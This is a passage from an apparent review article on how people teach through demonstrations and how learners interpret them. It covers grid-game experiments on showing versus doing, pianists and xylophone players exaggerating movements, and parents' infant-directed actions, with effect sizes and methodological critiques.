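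Participants gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Both groups knew whether the jumpers were strong or weak. In the Show group, a partner would watch and then have to say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and the demonstrator would win or lose 50 points depending on the answer. There were 16 rounds.

The Show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the Do group (p < 0.0001), a derived effect size of d = 1.17. They took more trouble to use the jumpers even though they lost a point for every additional step, which answers the objection that showing carried no penalty in the coloured-tile experiment.

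The Show group's jumps were also more likely to be risky, meaning that the marker could have landed on a red tile. The odds of a risky jump were about 2.7 times as high as in the Do group (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 4.3), which converts to a d of about 0.54.

Risky jumps are interesting because they suggest that demonstrators expect observers to think about their intentions. Suppose there is a red tile directly beyond a jumper, and going around it takes two extra steps. Trying to jump over the red tile costs 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, while the detour costs 2 in both cases. With λ = 1, someone who is only doing the task would try the jump about 38% of the time with strong jumpers, but only 0.4% of the time with weak ones. (This leaves out small differences in the number of steps after landing.)

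If the jump fails and the marker lands on the red tile, an observer who considers only what the jumper did would conclude that the jumper is probably weak, giving "strong" a probability of 25%. An observer who also considers why anyone would attempt this jump would still give "strong" a probability of 97%. The attempt is the main evidence, and on average it loses the demonstrator only half a point more than the detour.

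Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators who planned for an observer who considers intentions and demonstrators who planned for one who ignores them. Both jumped more than someone who was merely doing the task, but only those who planned for an observer who considers intentions took more risky jumps. To an observer who ignores intentions, a risky jump is no more informative than a jump over a harmless tile, so the demonstrator has no reason to take more risks. Ho and colleagues conclude that only the model in which the observer considers intentions predicts how people behaved.

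There is independent evidence that observers interpret risks this way. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger, in *You must know something I dont*, propose that people who see someone take an extreme risk assume that the person has private information, not that they enjoy risk. In their task, an agent can take three guaranteed tokens or guess which of several boxes contains four. Even with only two boxes, a random guess yields two tokens on average, so guessing makes sense only for someone with a good idea of where the tokens are.

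But the risky jumps may have a simpler explanation. A correct answer from the partner earned the demonstrator 100 points more than a wrong one, so losing 10 points on a red tile may not have seemed important. Someone who wanted the partner to see as many jumps as possible might have used whichever jumper was closest, without thinking about intentions. That would also produce a higher proportion of risky jumps than in the Do group, where people had good reason to avoid them.

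The two explanations lead to different predictions when the jumpers are weak. A demonstrator who wants to reveal their own expectations should avoid jumping towards red tiles in those rounds, whereas one who only wants to display many jumps should take more risks with both weak and strong jumpers. The odds ratio of 2.7 combines the two kinds of round, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations by itself.

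The likelihood-ratio tests favoured belief-directed planning much more strongly for the Show group than for the Do group. The average statistic per person was 32.4 in the Show group and 4.5 in the Do group, where about 3 was again expected by chance. This time, the Do group's small improvement was statistically significant. Since these people had no observer to inform, the extra parameters must also capture some habits unrelated to teaching.

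### How large are the differences?

The table collects the main results. Ho and colleagues report the averages and test statistics, and the values of d are derived from them.

| Measure | Do group | Show group | Derived d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer routes to & or %, out of 3 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| Swerving routes to #, out of 3 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Variety of coloured tiles (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
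| Share of visits on coloured tiles | 82% | 87% | 0.82 |
| Revisited tiles | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.74 or 1.5 |
| Jumps per round | – | 0.71 more | 1.17 |
| Risky jumps, as a share of all jumps | – | odds 2.7 times as high | 0.54 |

Most of these effects are large by the usual convention, but they are based on each person's average over several rounds. Averaging removes much of the random variation in behaviour, which makes d larger than it would be for a single demonstration. An observer who saw only one route would therefore find it harder to tell the groups apart than you would expect from the table. The three coloured-tile measures also come from the same routes, so they are not independent evidence. For example, a person who steps back and forth between two safe colours scores higher on both variety and revisits.

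### Did the instructions produce the effect?

The Show group was told to show something and had a financial incentive to do it. They may have understood only that the experimenters wanted them to do something unusual. This explanation is hard to dismiss in the first experiment, because the Show group took the clearer routes only somewhat more often than chance and also swerved, which the model had not predicted. Someone who just wanted to make their moves noticeable might do the same.

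The other two experiments are harder to explain in this way. The instructions did not mention visiting more colours, looping or taking risks. Most unusual ways of moving on a board of coloured tiles would have lost points or given the observer little information. The Show group instead made extra visits to informative tiles, with no detectable loss of points. Making the doing model more random did not reproduce this pattern. The demonstrators must have had some idea of what an observer would find useful.

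Practice probably helped them with this. Before demonstrating, everyone had tried to discover the same kind of information themselves, so they knew what an uninformed player would wonder. They also knew every possibility (eight combinations of colours, or two kinds of jumpers), whereas the people who taught beginners about the block machine had no such list.

The payments also limit the conclusion. Because 100 points depended on the partner's answer, even a completely selfish person should have been willing to spend a few on extra jumps. The results show that people can make their actions more informative when asked and paid to, but not how often they would do so without being asked.

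The groups also differed in three ways at once, because only the Show group had an observer, an instruction to inform the observer and a bonus for succeeding. None of the experiments included people who knew that someone was watching but earned money only for their own score. Such a group would show whether an audience alone changes how people act. Another group, given the instruction but no bonus, would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the money.

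## Watching a demonstration: what learners gain from being taught

Learners may gain both from seeing a better demonstration and from knowing that it is meant to teach them. Ho and colleagues separated these effects by replaying the routes from the coloured-tile and jumper experiments for new people and telling only some of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach.

### Judging which colours are safe

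Experiment 1b in *Communication in Action* used all 464 routes from the coloured-tile board, half from the Do group. Each observer watched one route and judged whether orange, purple and cyan were safe or dangerous, gaining or losing 5 cents per answer. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half the observers read that their partner "knows that you are watching" and wanted to show them which colours were safe. The other half read nothing about the partner's intentions. Both instructions appeared with both kinds of route, so some people who watched a Do route wrongly believed their partner was teaching.

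Ho and colleagues had already reported this experiment in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. Two people watched each route with each instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers. The two papers share the same demonstrators and almost certainly the same observers, so they count as one experiment.

The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high for Show routes as for Do routes (p < 0.001), and 1.14 times as high for observers who had read that their partner was teaching (p = 0.04). These figures are odds ratios, though Ho and colleagues call them increases in accuracy. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the first amounts to only about seven more correct answers per hundred, and the second to about two.

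Seeing a Show route rather than a Do route helped observers by a d of only about 0.22, although the Show and Do groups had differed by at least 0.74 on every measure of how they moved on this board. The gap is partly because those measures averaged eight rounds, while this one concerns single judgments. The combination of safe colours also affected observers' accuracy more than the kind of route did. When a combination was one standard deviation easier than average, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high.

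Knowing about the teaching raised confidence by 3.6 points and watching a Show route raised it by 3.3, so the two had similar effects on confidence but not on accuracy. We would expect something like this from the pavement example, where the knowledge makes the learner surer without changing any guesses. But people may also feel surer of their answers simply because they think someone is helping them. The instruction also implied that the partner knew which colours were safe, which would have reassured anyone who had doubted it.

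Pragmatic reasoning should help more with Show routes than with Do routes, because a pragmatic learner infers too much from the colours a partner avoids when the partner is only doing the task. The estimated odds ratios are in the expected direction, at about 1.19 for Show routes and 1.09 for Do routes, but the difference is far from significant (p = 0.52).

Ho and colleagues' simulated observers also did better with Show routes and with pragmatic reasoning. The agreement is only qualitative, because they chose the settings to make the simulated routes resemble people's. Their literal learner expects a careless demonstrator (λ = 3), who would take a step that lost 2 points about a third of the time, even if the alternative lost none. The simulated people who were just doing the task had λ = 0.08 and would almost never do this. The model also predicts how beliefs develop during a demonstration,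 but Ho and colleagues say their experiment did not test this prediction directly.

### Judging whether jumpers are strong

In Experiment 2b, 320 observers saw the routes from the jumper board, with four observers for each of the 80 demonstrators. Each observer watched all 16 of their partner's rounds, as many times as they liked, and judged after each one whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Two of the four had read that their partner was trying to show them this.

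This time the Show routes helped more and the instruction made no difference. Ho and colleagues report that Show routes increased correctness 2.31 times, but their coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.46. Either figure would raise the accuracy of an observer who is otherwise right 75% of the time to about 87 or 88%.

| Outcome | Show route instead of Do route | Knowing that the partner is teaching |
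|---|---|---|
| Coloured tiles: odds of a correct answer | 1.49 times (1.20 to 1.85) | 1.14 times (1.00 to 1.29) |
| Coloured tiles: confidence out of 100 | 3.3 points higher | 3.6 points higher |
| Jumpers: odds of a correct answer | 2.46 times (1.7 to 3.5) | 0.99 times (0.81 to 1.20) |
| Jumpers: confidence | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported coefficients. The interval for the instruction in the jumper experiment includes 1.14, so the result is consistent with the small benefit in the coloured-tile experiment. The precision-weighted average of the two estimates is an odds ratio of about 1.09 (0.98 to 1.22). Together, the experiments are compatible with a small benefit or none.

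Ho and colleagues offer two explanations for the null result. The first is that observers had only two possibilities to distinguish, compared with eight combinations of colours. This may be part of the reason, but observers could still reason pragmatically about two possibilities. For example, if they saw a helpful partner pass up an easy jump, they could infer that the jumpers were weak.

Their other explanation is that the Show and Do routes differed so much that the observer's interpretation could have little effect. This is more plausible for the Show routes, which may have made the answer obvious, than for the Do routes.

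The kind of evidence probably mattered too. On the coloured tiles, observers could learn only from the partner's choices, because the replay did not show the points. On the jumper board, they could also see whether each jump worked. A successful jump is three times as likely with strong jumpers as with weak ones, whatever the demonstrator intended. After two successes in a row, even an observer who ignored intentions could be 90% sure that the jumpers were strong. Ho and colleagues' simulations predicted no effect of the instruction here, so the null result is not evidence against their model.

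Beliefs about intentions can have larger effects when a choice is the only evidence. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, showed adults a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held a single toy, and the other held an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys and used an invented word to ask for one of them. If it had wanted the toy that was on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the table with only that toy, so it probably wanted the different one.

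In three experiments, people chose the different toy 74 to 80% of the time when the animal had turned on purpose, but only 53 to 64% of the time when it had not. These averages correspond to odds ratios between about 1.7 and 3.5. However, an unintentional turn gives the learner no information about what the animal wants, whereas even the Do routes were intentional. Bohn and Frank's comparison therefore removes much more information than Ho and colleagues' did.

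### An algorithm that assumes nobody is teaching

Ho and colleagues also gave the coloured-tile routes to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task and searches for the reward function that makes the observed moves most likely. The human observers knew that each colour was worth either 0 or −2 points, but the algorithm was not given this information and had to estimate each colour's value on a continuous scale.

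The algorithm's estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learned from Show routes, both for people's routes and for simulated ones. *Showing versus Doing* presents this comparison in a graph without a statistical test, so it is hard to say how reliable the difference is. But it suggests that even a learner with no concept of teaching can benefit from showing.

Ho and colleagues did not allow the algorithm to give any colour a positive value, which may have helped. To a literal learner, stepping back and forth between two safe tiles looks like a preference for them, so without this restriction the algorithm could have inferred that these tiles earned points.

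### Recognising showing without being told

The instruction may also have had so little effect because observers who had not read it realised anyway that their partner was teaching. This would have been easier in the jumper experiment, where they watched 16 rounds instead of one. Ho and colleagues tested whether the routes contained enough information for this, using a simulated observer that was not told whether the demonstrator was trying to inform. The probability it assigned to the demonstrator trying to inform ended up about 9 percentage points higher for Show routes than for Do routes on the coloured tiles, and 17 points higher on the jumper board.

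*People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines how people recognise that an action is meant to communicate. One possible clue is an ostensive cue, a signal such as eye contact that shows the action is meant for the observer. Royka and colleagues propose that people also consider whether a movement makes sense as an attempt to achieve a physical goal. If they can quickly tell that it does not, they infer that it is meant to communicate.

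In the first study, participants watched a dot representing a walker and judged whether the walker was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. Across 23 paths, the more a path deviated from the shortest route, the higher its average rating (r = 0.80, and 0.87 in a preregistered replication). These correlations use average ratings, so individual judgments were less predictable. In the second study, repeating a movement made it look more communicative. The looping on the coloured tiles has both features, because it lengthens the route and repeats steps.

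People rated the same path as much less communicative when barriers explained it. The average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7, and from 4.92 to 3.06 in the replication. The ratings therefore depended on more than the path's shape.

Royka and colleagues tested whether participants chose "communicating" only because they could not think of anything else the walker might be doing. They asked other people to explain the paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, and to rate how hard this was. Stranger paths were not significantly harder to explain, but the replication leaves some doubt because its correlation was 0.38, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.83, although a regression on the same data was not significant (p = 0.19).

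Later studies used videos of a woman whose eyes were never visible. She performed ordinary actions, such as wiping her hands, or made similar movements in a place where they could not achieve anything. Participants found movements more communicative when they were displaced in this way or repeated. The pattern also appeared when participants only had to guess whether someone else was in the room, and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon.

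But pointless movement is not always the strongest signal. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues filmed an actress performing 30 actions, such as twisting a puzzle cube, with the object in her hand, on the table within reach, or absent. Her hand movements were the same in all three versions. Thirty students rated how communicative the actions were on a 7-point scale, and the average was 5.29 when the object was on the table, 4.23 when it was in her hand and 3.87 when it was absent.

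The movement achieved just as little without the object as it did when the object lay on the table, but viewers identified the action correctly 42% of the time, compared with 85% when they could see the object. An action seems to look most communicative when people recognise its usual purpose and can see that the action is not achieving it. This is compatible with the earlier videos, because people may still recognise a hand-wiping movement when it is made in the wrong place.

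Observers can also explain a strange movement without assuming it is meant for them. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* notes that adults who see someone move inefficiently often assume the movement itself is the goal, as in dancing.

### Finding the message in a route

Observers who know that someone is trying to inform them still have to work out which part of the behaviour matters. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, studied this with a two-player game. The sender moves a token from the start to their own goal and must use the route to show the receiver where the receiver's goal is. The players cannot communicate in any other way. If the receiver finds the goal, they earn ten points minus the number of steps. Two samples, of 29 and 31 pairs, played 120 rounds each.

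Senders most often stepped off their path into the receiver's goal and back out again. When they did, receivers found the goal 87% of the time in one sample and 88% in the other. The success rates were 63% and 76% when senders moved back and forth between the goal and the next square, and 42% and 29% when they passed through the goal without marking it.

These differences partly reflect the layout of the board. Stepping in and out was most common when the receiver's goal was off the sender's direct path, which made the goal stand out. The other two strategies were more common when the goal was on the direct path, so comparing those two with each other is fairer, although senders still chose which to use.

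Buidze and colleagues explain the strategies in terms of surprise. People expect a moving object to keep going in the same direction, find a turn less likely, and find a reversal least likely. In their model, the sender makes a surprising move to mark the receiver's goal and then heads straight for their own goal. This model fitted the senders' moves better than two simpler versions did. Receivers' pupils also widened more at steps the model rated more surprising, which shows that receivers noticed those steps but doesn't show how they interpreted them.

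*Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* presents surprise as an alternative to detailed reasoning about what the other person will think, which can be demanding. Surprise could also explain part of the looping on the coloured tiles, since stepping back and forth draws attention to a tile. But a surprising move on an orange tile could equally mean that orange is safe or dangerous. To tell which, the observer has to consider that a demonstrator who knew orange was dangerous would lose 2 points with every visit.

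## Musicians and other skilled adults: exaggeration in measured movement

Unlike a demonstrator on a grid, who can only choose which tile to visit next, a musician can also inform a learner by varying how fast, how high or how hard they move, without changing which notes they play. Psychologists call this sensorimotor communication. They measure it with motion sensors or digital pianos, because the changes can be as small as a few milliseconds.

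People may slow down in front of a learner simply because they are being careful, and the learner can't tell from a slower performance which feature matters. But if a pianist exaggerates note length when teaching note length, and loudness when teaching loudness, they have probably considered what the learner needs to notice. The most useful experiments therefore compare what people exaggerate when they teach different things.

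### A higher mallet on a virtual xylophone

*Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination* (McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz, 2018) compared teaching with playing together. McEllin's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, gives the full account. The researchers projected ten xylophone keys onto a table and attached a motion sensor to the mallet. The players had no musical training and were expert only in the four-note melodies they had just practised. In the teaching experiment, 12 demonstrators played each melody alone, wearing headphones while their partner faced the wall. They then played it twice for the partner, who had to reproduce it.

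Demonstrators lifted the mallet higher between keys when they were teaching (p = 0.004). The derived d, which compares each person with themselves, is about 1.0, but with only 12 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7. The teaching performance always came after the solo one, but practice is unlikely to explain the difference, because height did not change significantly over three rounds of practice. Speed did not differ significantly between the solo and teaching performances. For the downward stroke, however, the derived d is about 0.6, which an experiment this small would detect only about half the time, so a real change in speed is still possible.

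In two further experiments, also with 12 pairs each, a leader and a follower tried to play the melody in synchrony. Leaders again lifted the mallet higher than when they played alone, and they also lowered it more slowly, even if the follower already knew the melody. They raised it more slowly only if the follower did not know the melody. McEllin suggests that a slow rise helps the partner see which key comes next, while a slow descent helps them predict when the mallet will land. The published paper concludes that some movement cues are specific to coordination but none are unique to teaching.

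The extra height could help a learner separate the notes, help a partner predict them, or hold someone's attention. It could also be a reaction to having company, since nobody watched or heard the solo performances. McEllin describes a synchronised tapping experiment by Vesper and Richardson that makes this last explanation less likely. Leaders moved their hands higher when followers could see the whole movement than when they could see only its start and end.

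*Praxis, demonstration and pantomime* (2024), a newer motion-capture study, also found that teaching resembles other kinds of communication. It compared ordinary actions with demonstrations for a learner and with pantomimes, which people performed without the object so that someone could recognise the action. People slowed down and exaggerated their movements in both the demonstrations and the pantomimes. However, communicative movements are not consistently slower. *Signers and Speakers Show Distinct Temporal Kinematic Signatures* cites several studies in which they reached higher peak speeds than other movements.

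### Teaching note length or loudness

In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) tested directly whether people exaggerate the feature they are teaching. Pianists played a melody marked for either articulation or dynamics (loudness). Articulation is how connected the notes are; they overlap slightly in legato and are short and separate in staccato.

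Each pianist played the melody eight times per technique as if teaching students, and eight times as if performing to an audience. The imagined students already knew the notes and wanted to learn the marked technique by listening. Because both versions had imagined listeners, this comparison isolates the intention to teach better than the grid and xylophone experiments did.

In the first experiment, 31 pianists played a simple exercise based on a scale. In the second, 20 pianists played a passage adapted from a Clementi sonatina. The digital piano recorded loudness as the speed of each key press, with values from 0 to 127.

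| Technique taught | Measure | Exercise: performing → teaching | Sonatina: performing → teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | Gap between staccato notes | 128 → 134 ms | 74 → 76% of the time between notes |
| Articulation | Overlap of legato notes | 14 → 16 ms (not significant) | 12 → 12% of the time between notes |
| Articulation | Time from one note to the next | 185 → 190 ms | 95 → 97% of the metronome's |
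| Dynamics | Difference between loud and soft notes | 20.7 → 22.2 | 19.1 → 22.7 |
| Dynamics | Rise at a change from soft to loud | 20.9 → 24.3 | 16.1 → 20.7 |
| Dynamics | Drop at a change from loud to soft | 11.7 → 14.1 | 14.1 → 17.3 |
| Dynamics | Time from one note to the next | 186 → 186 ms | 96 → 96% of the metronome's |

When teaching articulation, pianists made staccato notes more separate. When teaching dynamics, they increased the contrast between loud and soft, including at the points where one changed to the other. Tominaga and colleagues first found the effect at these points in an exploratory analysis, then predicted it for the sonatina and found it again. Legato did not change significantly, perhaps because pianists cannot connect the notes much more without slowing down.

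The changes were consistent but small. Comparing each pianist with themselves gives a derived d of about 0.5 to 0.9 for the taught features. But the staccato gaps in the exercise grew by only 5 ms, and the standard deviation between pianists was about 20 ms, which gives a d of about 0.27 on the scale used for separate groups.

### How specific were the changes?

When pianists taught dynamics, neither their tempo nor their articulation changed significantly in either experiment. When they taught articulation, they slowed down by about 2%. If they had just been playing more carefully in general, they would probably have slowed down in both cases. Tominaga and colleagues suggest that a slower tempo may help students hear how notes connect but would not help them hear loudness.

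They also conclude that pianists did not change irrelevant features, but the first experiment does not fully support this. When pianists taught articulation, the difference in loudness between staccato and legato notes shifted by 1.9 points (p = 0.011), more than the 1.5 points by which they increased the contrast between loud and soft when teaching loudness. In the second experiment, the irrelevant change was not significant (p = 0.71), and the relevant one was larger, at 3.6 points.

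The second experiment also addresses two other problems with the first. In the first experiment, the staccato gaps would have grown by about 3 ms, more than half of the change, if pianists had stretched everything in proportion to their slower tempo. For the sonatina in the second experiment, the researchers measured each gap relative to the time between notes, so a proportional slowdown cannot explain the increase. The original instructions had also emphasized expression less for performing than for teaching, so pianists might have followed the markings more closely when teaching only because they were reminded to. After the researchers corrected the instructions, the contrast in loudness increased more than it had before, which makes that explanation less likely.

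None of the pianists had a real student. Only about a third of those in the first experiment and half of those in the second had ever taught, usually for just a few years, so the results may not apply to experienced teachers.

### Responding to a student's weaknesses

A teacher who wants to inform should also consider what the student can already do. Tominaga (2023), in *The Sound of Teaching Music*, played 16 artificial recordings of the sonatina to 20 pianists and told them that each came from a different student. A quarter of the recordings followed the markings for both articulation and dynamics, a quarter followed neither, and the rest followed only one. After each recording, the pianist played the piece to teach that student.

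When the student's articulation was missing, pianists played longer legato (p = 0.029) and shorter staccato (p = 0.040) than when it was present. Missing dynamics had no significant effect on how loudly they played, but they played the soft passages more softly when the student's articulation was good, whether or not the dynamics were missing. Tominaga suggests they may have wanted to correct articulation first. They may also not have noticed the missing dynamics, or not have considered them a mistake. One pianist wrote that the students had "very different interpretations of the melody".

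This experiment also casts some doubt on the earlier study's results. Compared with their performances before any teaching, pianists in this experiment played longer legato, which had not changed significantly in the earlier study. Their staccato and their contrast at changes between loud and soft did not differ significantly, although both had changed in the earlier study. The two studies are not fully comparable, because the pianists in this one had to convey both techniques at once. Even so, it is unclear which exaggerations to expect outside the original task.

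What demonstrators emphasise may also depend on how well they understand the skill. Strachan and Becchio, in *Kinematic signatures of pedagogical communication*, taught people a movement task that involved both absolute and relative timing, then asked them to emphasise one of these for a new learner. Certain features of people's movements were related to how well they had learned relative timing, and the better learners changed these same features when they demonstrated. This suggests that people use what they have learned from their own practice when they teach, but the better learners may simply have had more control over their movements.

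### Do observers recognise the teaching?

McEllin showed people an animated dot that moved like a xylophone mallet and asked whether the player was playing alone or teaching. The 20 participants chose teaching more often when the mallet rose higher. Another group, who saw larger differences in speed, chose teaching more often when the movements were slow. When people instead had to choose between teaching and playing with a partner, overall speed made no significant difference, and a higher mallet made them slightly more likely to choose playing with a partner. Participants seem to have associated height and slowness with communication in general. Because the movements were artificial, these experiments show what people expect teaching to look like, but not whether they can recognise real teaching.

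Tominaga tested whether musicians with at least six years of training could recognize teaching in recordings from the two piano experiments. They heard each recording once and judged whether the pianist was teaching. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 20 listeners who heard the exercise were right 52.7% of the time, and another 20 who heard the sonatina were right 52.8% of the time. Both results are significantly better than chance, but for the exercise the difference is fewer than three extra correct answers out of 96.

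The listeners had consistent ideas about what teaching sounds like. When the music was marked for dynamics, more of them thought the pianist was teaching if the contrast between loud and soft was larger. For the exercise, they also tended to choose slower performances and those with more widely separated staccato notes. Their main problem was probably that pianists differ so much from one another. Based on the averages and spreads from the first piano experiment, even a perfect judge would be right only about 55% of the time using just the gaps between staccato notes, and about 57% using just the rise from soft to loud. A student who knows how their teacher normally plays might do better.

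The preprint of these listening experiments, *What makes musicians infer teaching intentions?* (2022), suggests that people may recognise some teaching intentions more easily in simple music. Exaggerated articulation influenced judgments only for the exercise, but accuracy was almost the same for both pieces.

### Does exaggeration help people learn?

None of these experiments shows that students learn more from exaggerated demonstrations. The xylophone students made mistakes on about 8 to 11% of their notes, but they all saw teaching performances, so there was no comparison group. McEllin proposes showing learners recordings with artificially altered movements, which would isolate the effect of each change. Tominaga and colleagues leave open how learners benefit, and whether it helps them to understand what the teacher intends.

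Exaggeration can also mislead a student who takes it literally. Tominaga interviewed six music teachers and two students. One piano teacher described exaggerating to make a point and then finding that students overdid it the next week. The teacher then asked them to tone it down, but thought it was useful for them to have tried "the extreme version" first. A student learning from a recording wouldn't get that correction and would have to work out how much of what they heard was only for teaching.

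## Parents showing objects to infants

Parents exaggerate their movements when they show a toy to a baby. Unlike a piano teacher with a student, they can't explain which parts of the demonstration are exaggerated. Psychologists use the terms infant-directed action and motionese for the way adults change how they handle objects in front of infants. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn introduced the term motionese in 2002 by analogy with motherese, the lilting speech that adults use with babies.

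*Evidence for 'motionese'* reports an experiment in which 51 mothers were filmed demonstrating five novel objects, either to their own infant (aged 6 to 8 or 11 to 13 months) or to an adult they knew. Coders rated each demonstration on eight features. Mothers with infants scored higher on six: closeness to the partner, range of motion, repetition, simplicity, enthusiasm and interactiveness. The ratings did not differ reliably for speed or punctuation (how sharply movements start and stop).

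The mothers who faced an adult were also demonstrating, so the comparison shows what parents change for an infant, but not how they handle objects when they are not teaching anyone.

In *Fathers show modifications of infant-directed action similar to that of mothers* (Rutherford and Przednowek, 2012), 21 mothers and 21 fathers each demonstrated two toys to their 12-month-old and to another adult. Five of the original six features again differed between demonstrations to infants and to adults, but simplicity did not, and this time parents moved more slowly for infants. An earlier thesis, *Uncovering the Scope of Infant-Directed Action* (Przednowek, 2009), analysed mothers and fathers separately. Mothers changed five features and fathers only three: speed, closeness and interactiveness. Direct comparisons of mothers and fathers, however, showed few differences. With groups of about 20, a feature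 can easily reach significance in one group but not the other.

### Measuring the movements

Raters find it hard to concentrate on one feature at a time, and a single rating for a whole session can hide differences between actions. Van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues tracked markers on parents' index fingers instead of using ratings in *Motion tracking of parents' infant- versus adult-directed actions* (2020). Forty parents, 37 of them mothers, showed their 14-month-olds four cylinders that looked alike except for colour. One rattled when shaken, one made a noise when twisted, one lit up when pressed, and one came apart when pulled.

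Each parent also demonstrated the objects to two adults, one before the infant's turn and one after. One adult was the experimenter, who knew the objects, and the other was an assistant who pretended not to know them. Parents believed the study was about how infants and adults learn, so they had no particular reason to monitor their own movements. The movement analysis covers the 31 parents with complete data.

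Parents brought all four objects closer to infants than to adults, and generally showed the effects for longer. Changes in size and speed depended on the action:

| Action | Length of the movement, with infants | Speed, with infants | Average number of demonstrations to infants | Infants' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake | Longer | Slower | 2.2 | 64% |
| Twist | No significant difference | Slower | 4.1 | 10% |
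| Press | Longer than for the experimenter | Faster than for the experimenter | 5.6 | 52% |
| Pull apart | No significant difference | No significant difference | 1.8 | 62% |

The derived within-parent d is about 0.6 for the longer movements and between 0.7 and 1.0 for the slower ones. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that parents slow down when the movement itself matters. An infant has to see how to twist the cylinder to make the noise, but how someone pulls the halves apart matters less than the fact that they separate. The finger's path to the button for the light is unimportant, and a large, fast approach might attract the infant's attention. This account fits the results, but it rests on only four objects, and the researchers call the findings exploratory.

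The researchers measured the length of the shaking movement as the total distance the finger moved during the action. Parents shook the rattle more slowly for infants but for longer, so the extra length could come from more shakes instead of wider ones. More shakes would be repetition within a single demonstration, not the greater range of motion that the coders had rated in 2002.

Parents may have repeated demonstrations mostly in reaction to the infant. The two adult partners usually saw each object demonstrated once, because they had practised the actions and performed them correctly straight away. Infants often failed, and parents gave the most demonstrations of the two objects that infants found hardest. A parent who had no particular style for infants, but repeated the demonstration after each failure, would produce the same pattern.

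Parents' movements did not differ significantly between the adult who seemed not to know the objects and the one who did. If parents were adjusting to what the observer already believed, their movements should have differed. But any adult can learn to press a button after seeing it done once, so parents may have seen no need to do more. The changes they made for infants must have depended on something other than the infants' ignorance of the objects, such as limited skill or attention.

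### A middling distance

Because parents and infants passed the objects back and forth, van Schaik and colleagues could compare the demonstrations just before an infant's success with those just before a failure. The demonstrations did not differ in size or speed, but those before successes were about 6 cm farther from the infant. The parent's finger was on average 485 mm across the 780 mm table before successes and 542 mm before failures (p = 0.008).

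Since parents came closer to infants than to adults, the researchers propose that there is a "just right" distance, neither too close nor too far. They suggest that an infant can't see all of a large movement if it is too close. In support of this, parents who shook the rattle farther from the infant also moved it more (r = −0.42). But no infant saw the objects at the distance parents used for adults, so the study can't show that this distance would have been too far for infants.

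The direction of cause is also uncertain, because parents might lean in after an infant has failed. They did not seem to lean in because they expected the infant to struggle, since parents who had rated their infant's motor skills highly before the session held the objects closer than those who had given average ratings.

### Do infants pay more attention?

Brand and Shallcross (2008) found that infants of 6 to 8 and 11 to 13 months preferred watching infant-directed demonstrations to adult-directed ones, even when the demonstrators' faces were blurred. Koterba and Iverson (2009) tried to isolate the features responsible by having parents of 8- to 10-month-olds use large or small movements, with or without repetition. Infants looked least when the movements were small and unrepeated. Repetition also changed how they explored the toys afterwards.

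Looking time doesn't show what an infant is attending to within a demonstration. In *Pupillometry as a Window on the Role of Motionese*, Kosie (2019) measured infants' pupils, which widen with attention or mental effort, while they watched videos of demonstrations. Their pupils widened at the boundaries between actions, but only in infant-directed demonstrations. Such demonstrations may therefore help infants break a stream of movement into parts, which they would have to do before copying any of it.

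In *How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration*, Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) tested whether large movements attract attention because of their size or because they are unusual. Fifteen-month-olds watched an animated figure stack rings, build a tower of cups and put balls in a bucket. Each infant saw one action always performed with normal movements, one always with large movements and one with an unpredictable mixture of the two. A cap hid the upper half of the figure's face.

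The researchers recorded theta activity, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical signals that tends to strengthen with attention. At the frontmost of three electrodes, theta activity was stronger for the mixture than for normal movements (derived d of 0.48) or large ones (0.56), but did not differ significantly between normal and large movements. The other two electrodes showed no significant effect. The analysis included only 23 of the 47 infants tested, partly because of an error in assigning the conditions.

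Meyer and colleagues then calculated how surprising each movement was, given what the infant had already seen. In their model, an infant who has seen n movements, k of them large, expects the next to be large with probability (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the movement that occurs. Constant exaggeration therefore soon stops being surprising, while a mixture of large and normal movements remains so. After two large and two normal movements, a large one has a probability of 1/2 and a surprise of 1. After four large ones in a row, another has a probability of 5/6 and a surprise of 0.26.

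Surprise predicted theta activity slightly better than a measure of the sequence's complexity did, but the researchers added this analysis after seeing the main result. Still, the finding agrees with that of Buidze and colleagues, who found that adults' pupils widened at surprising moves in the token game.

### Do they learn more?

The infants in the theta experiment could try the actions afterwards. With all the toys available, 2 of 23 infants performed the action they had seen with normal movements, 7 performed the one with large movements, and 6 performed the one with the mixture. With only the right toys available, 9, 12 and 12 of 22 infants did so. The mixture held attention better than large movements, but there is no sign that the infants learned more from it. Infants with stronger theta activity during the mixture were more likely to perform that action when they had only the right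 toys (a correlation of about 0.5), but this may be because some infants are generally more attentive.

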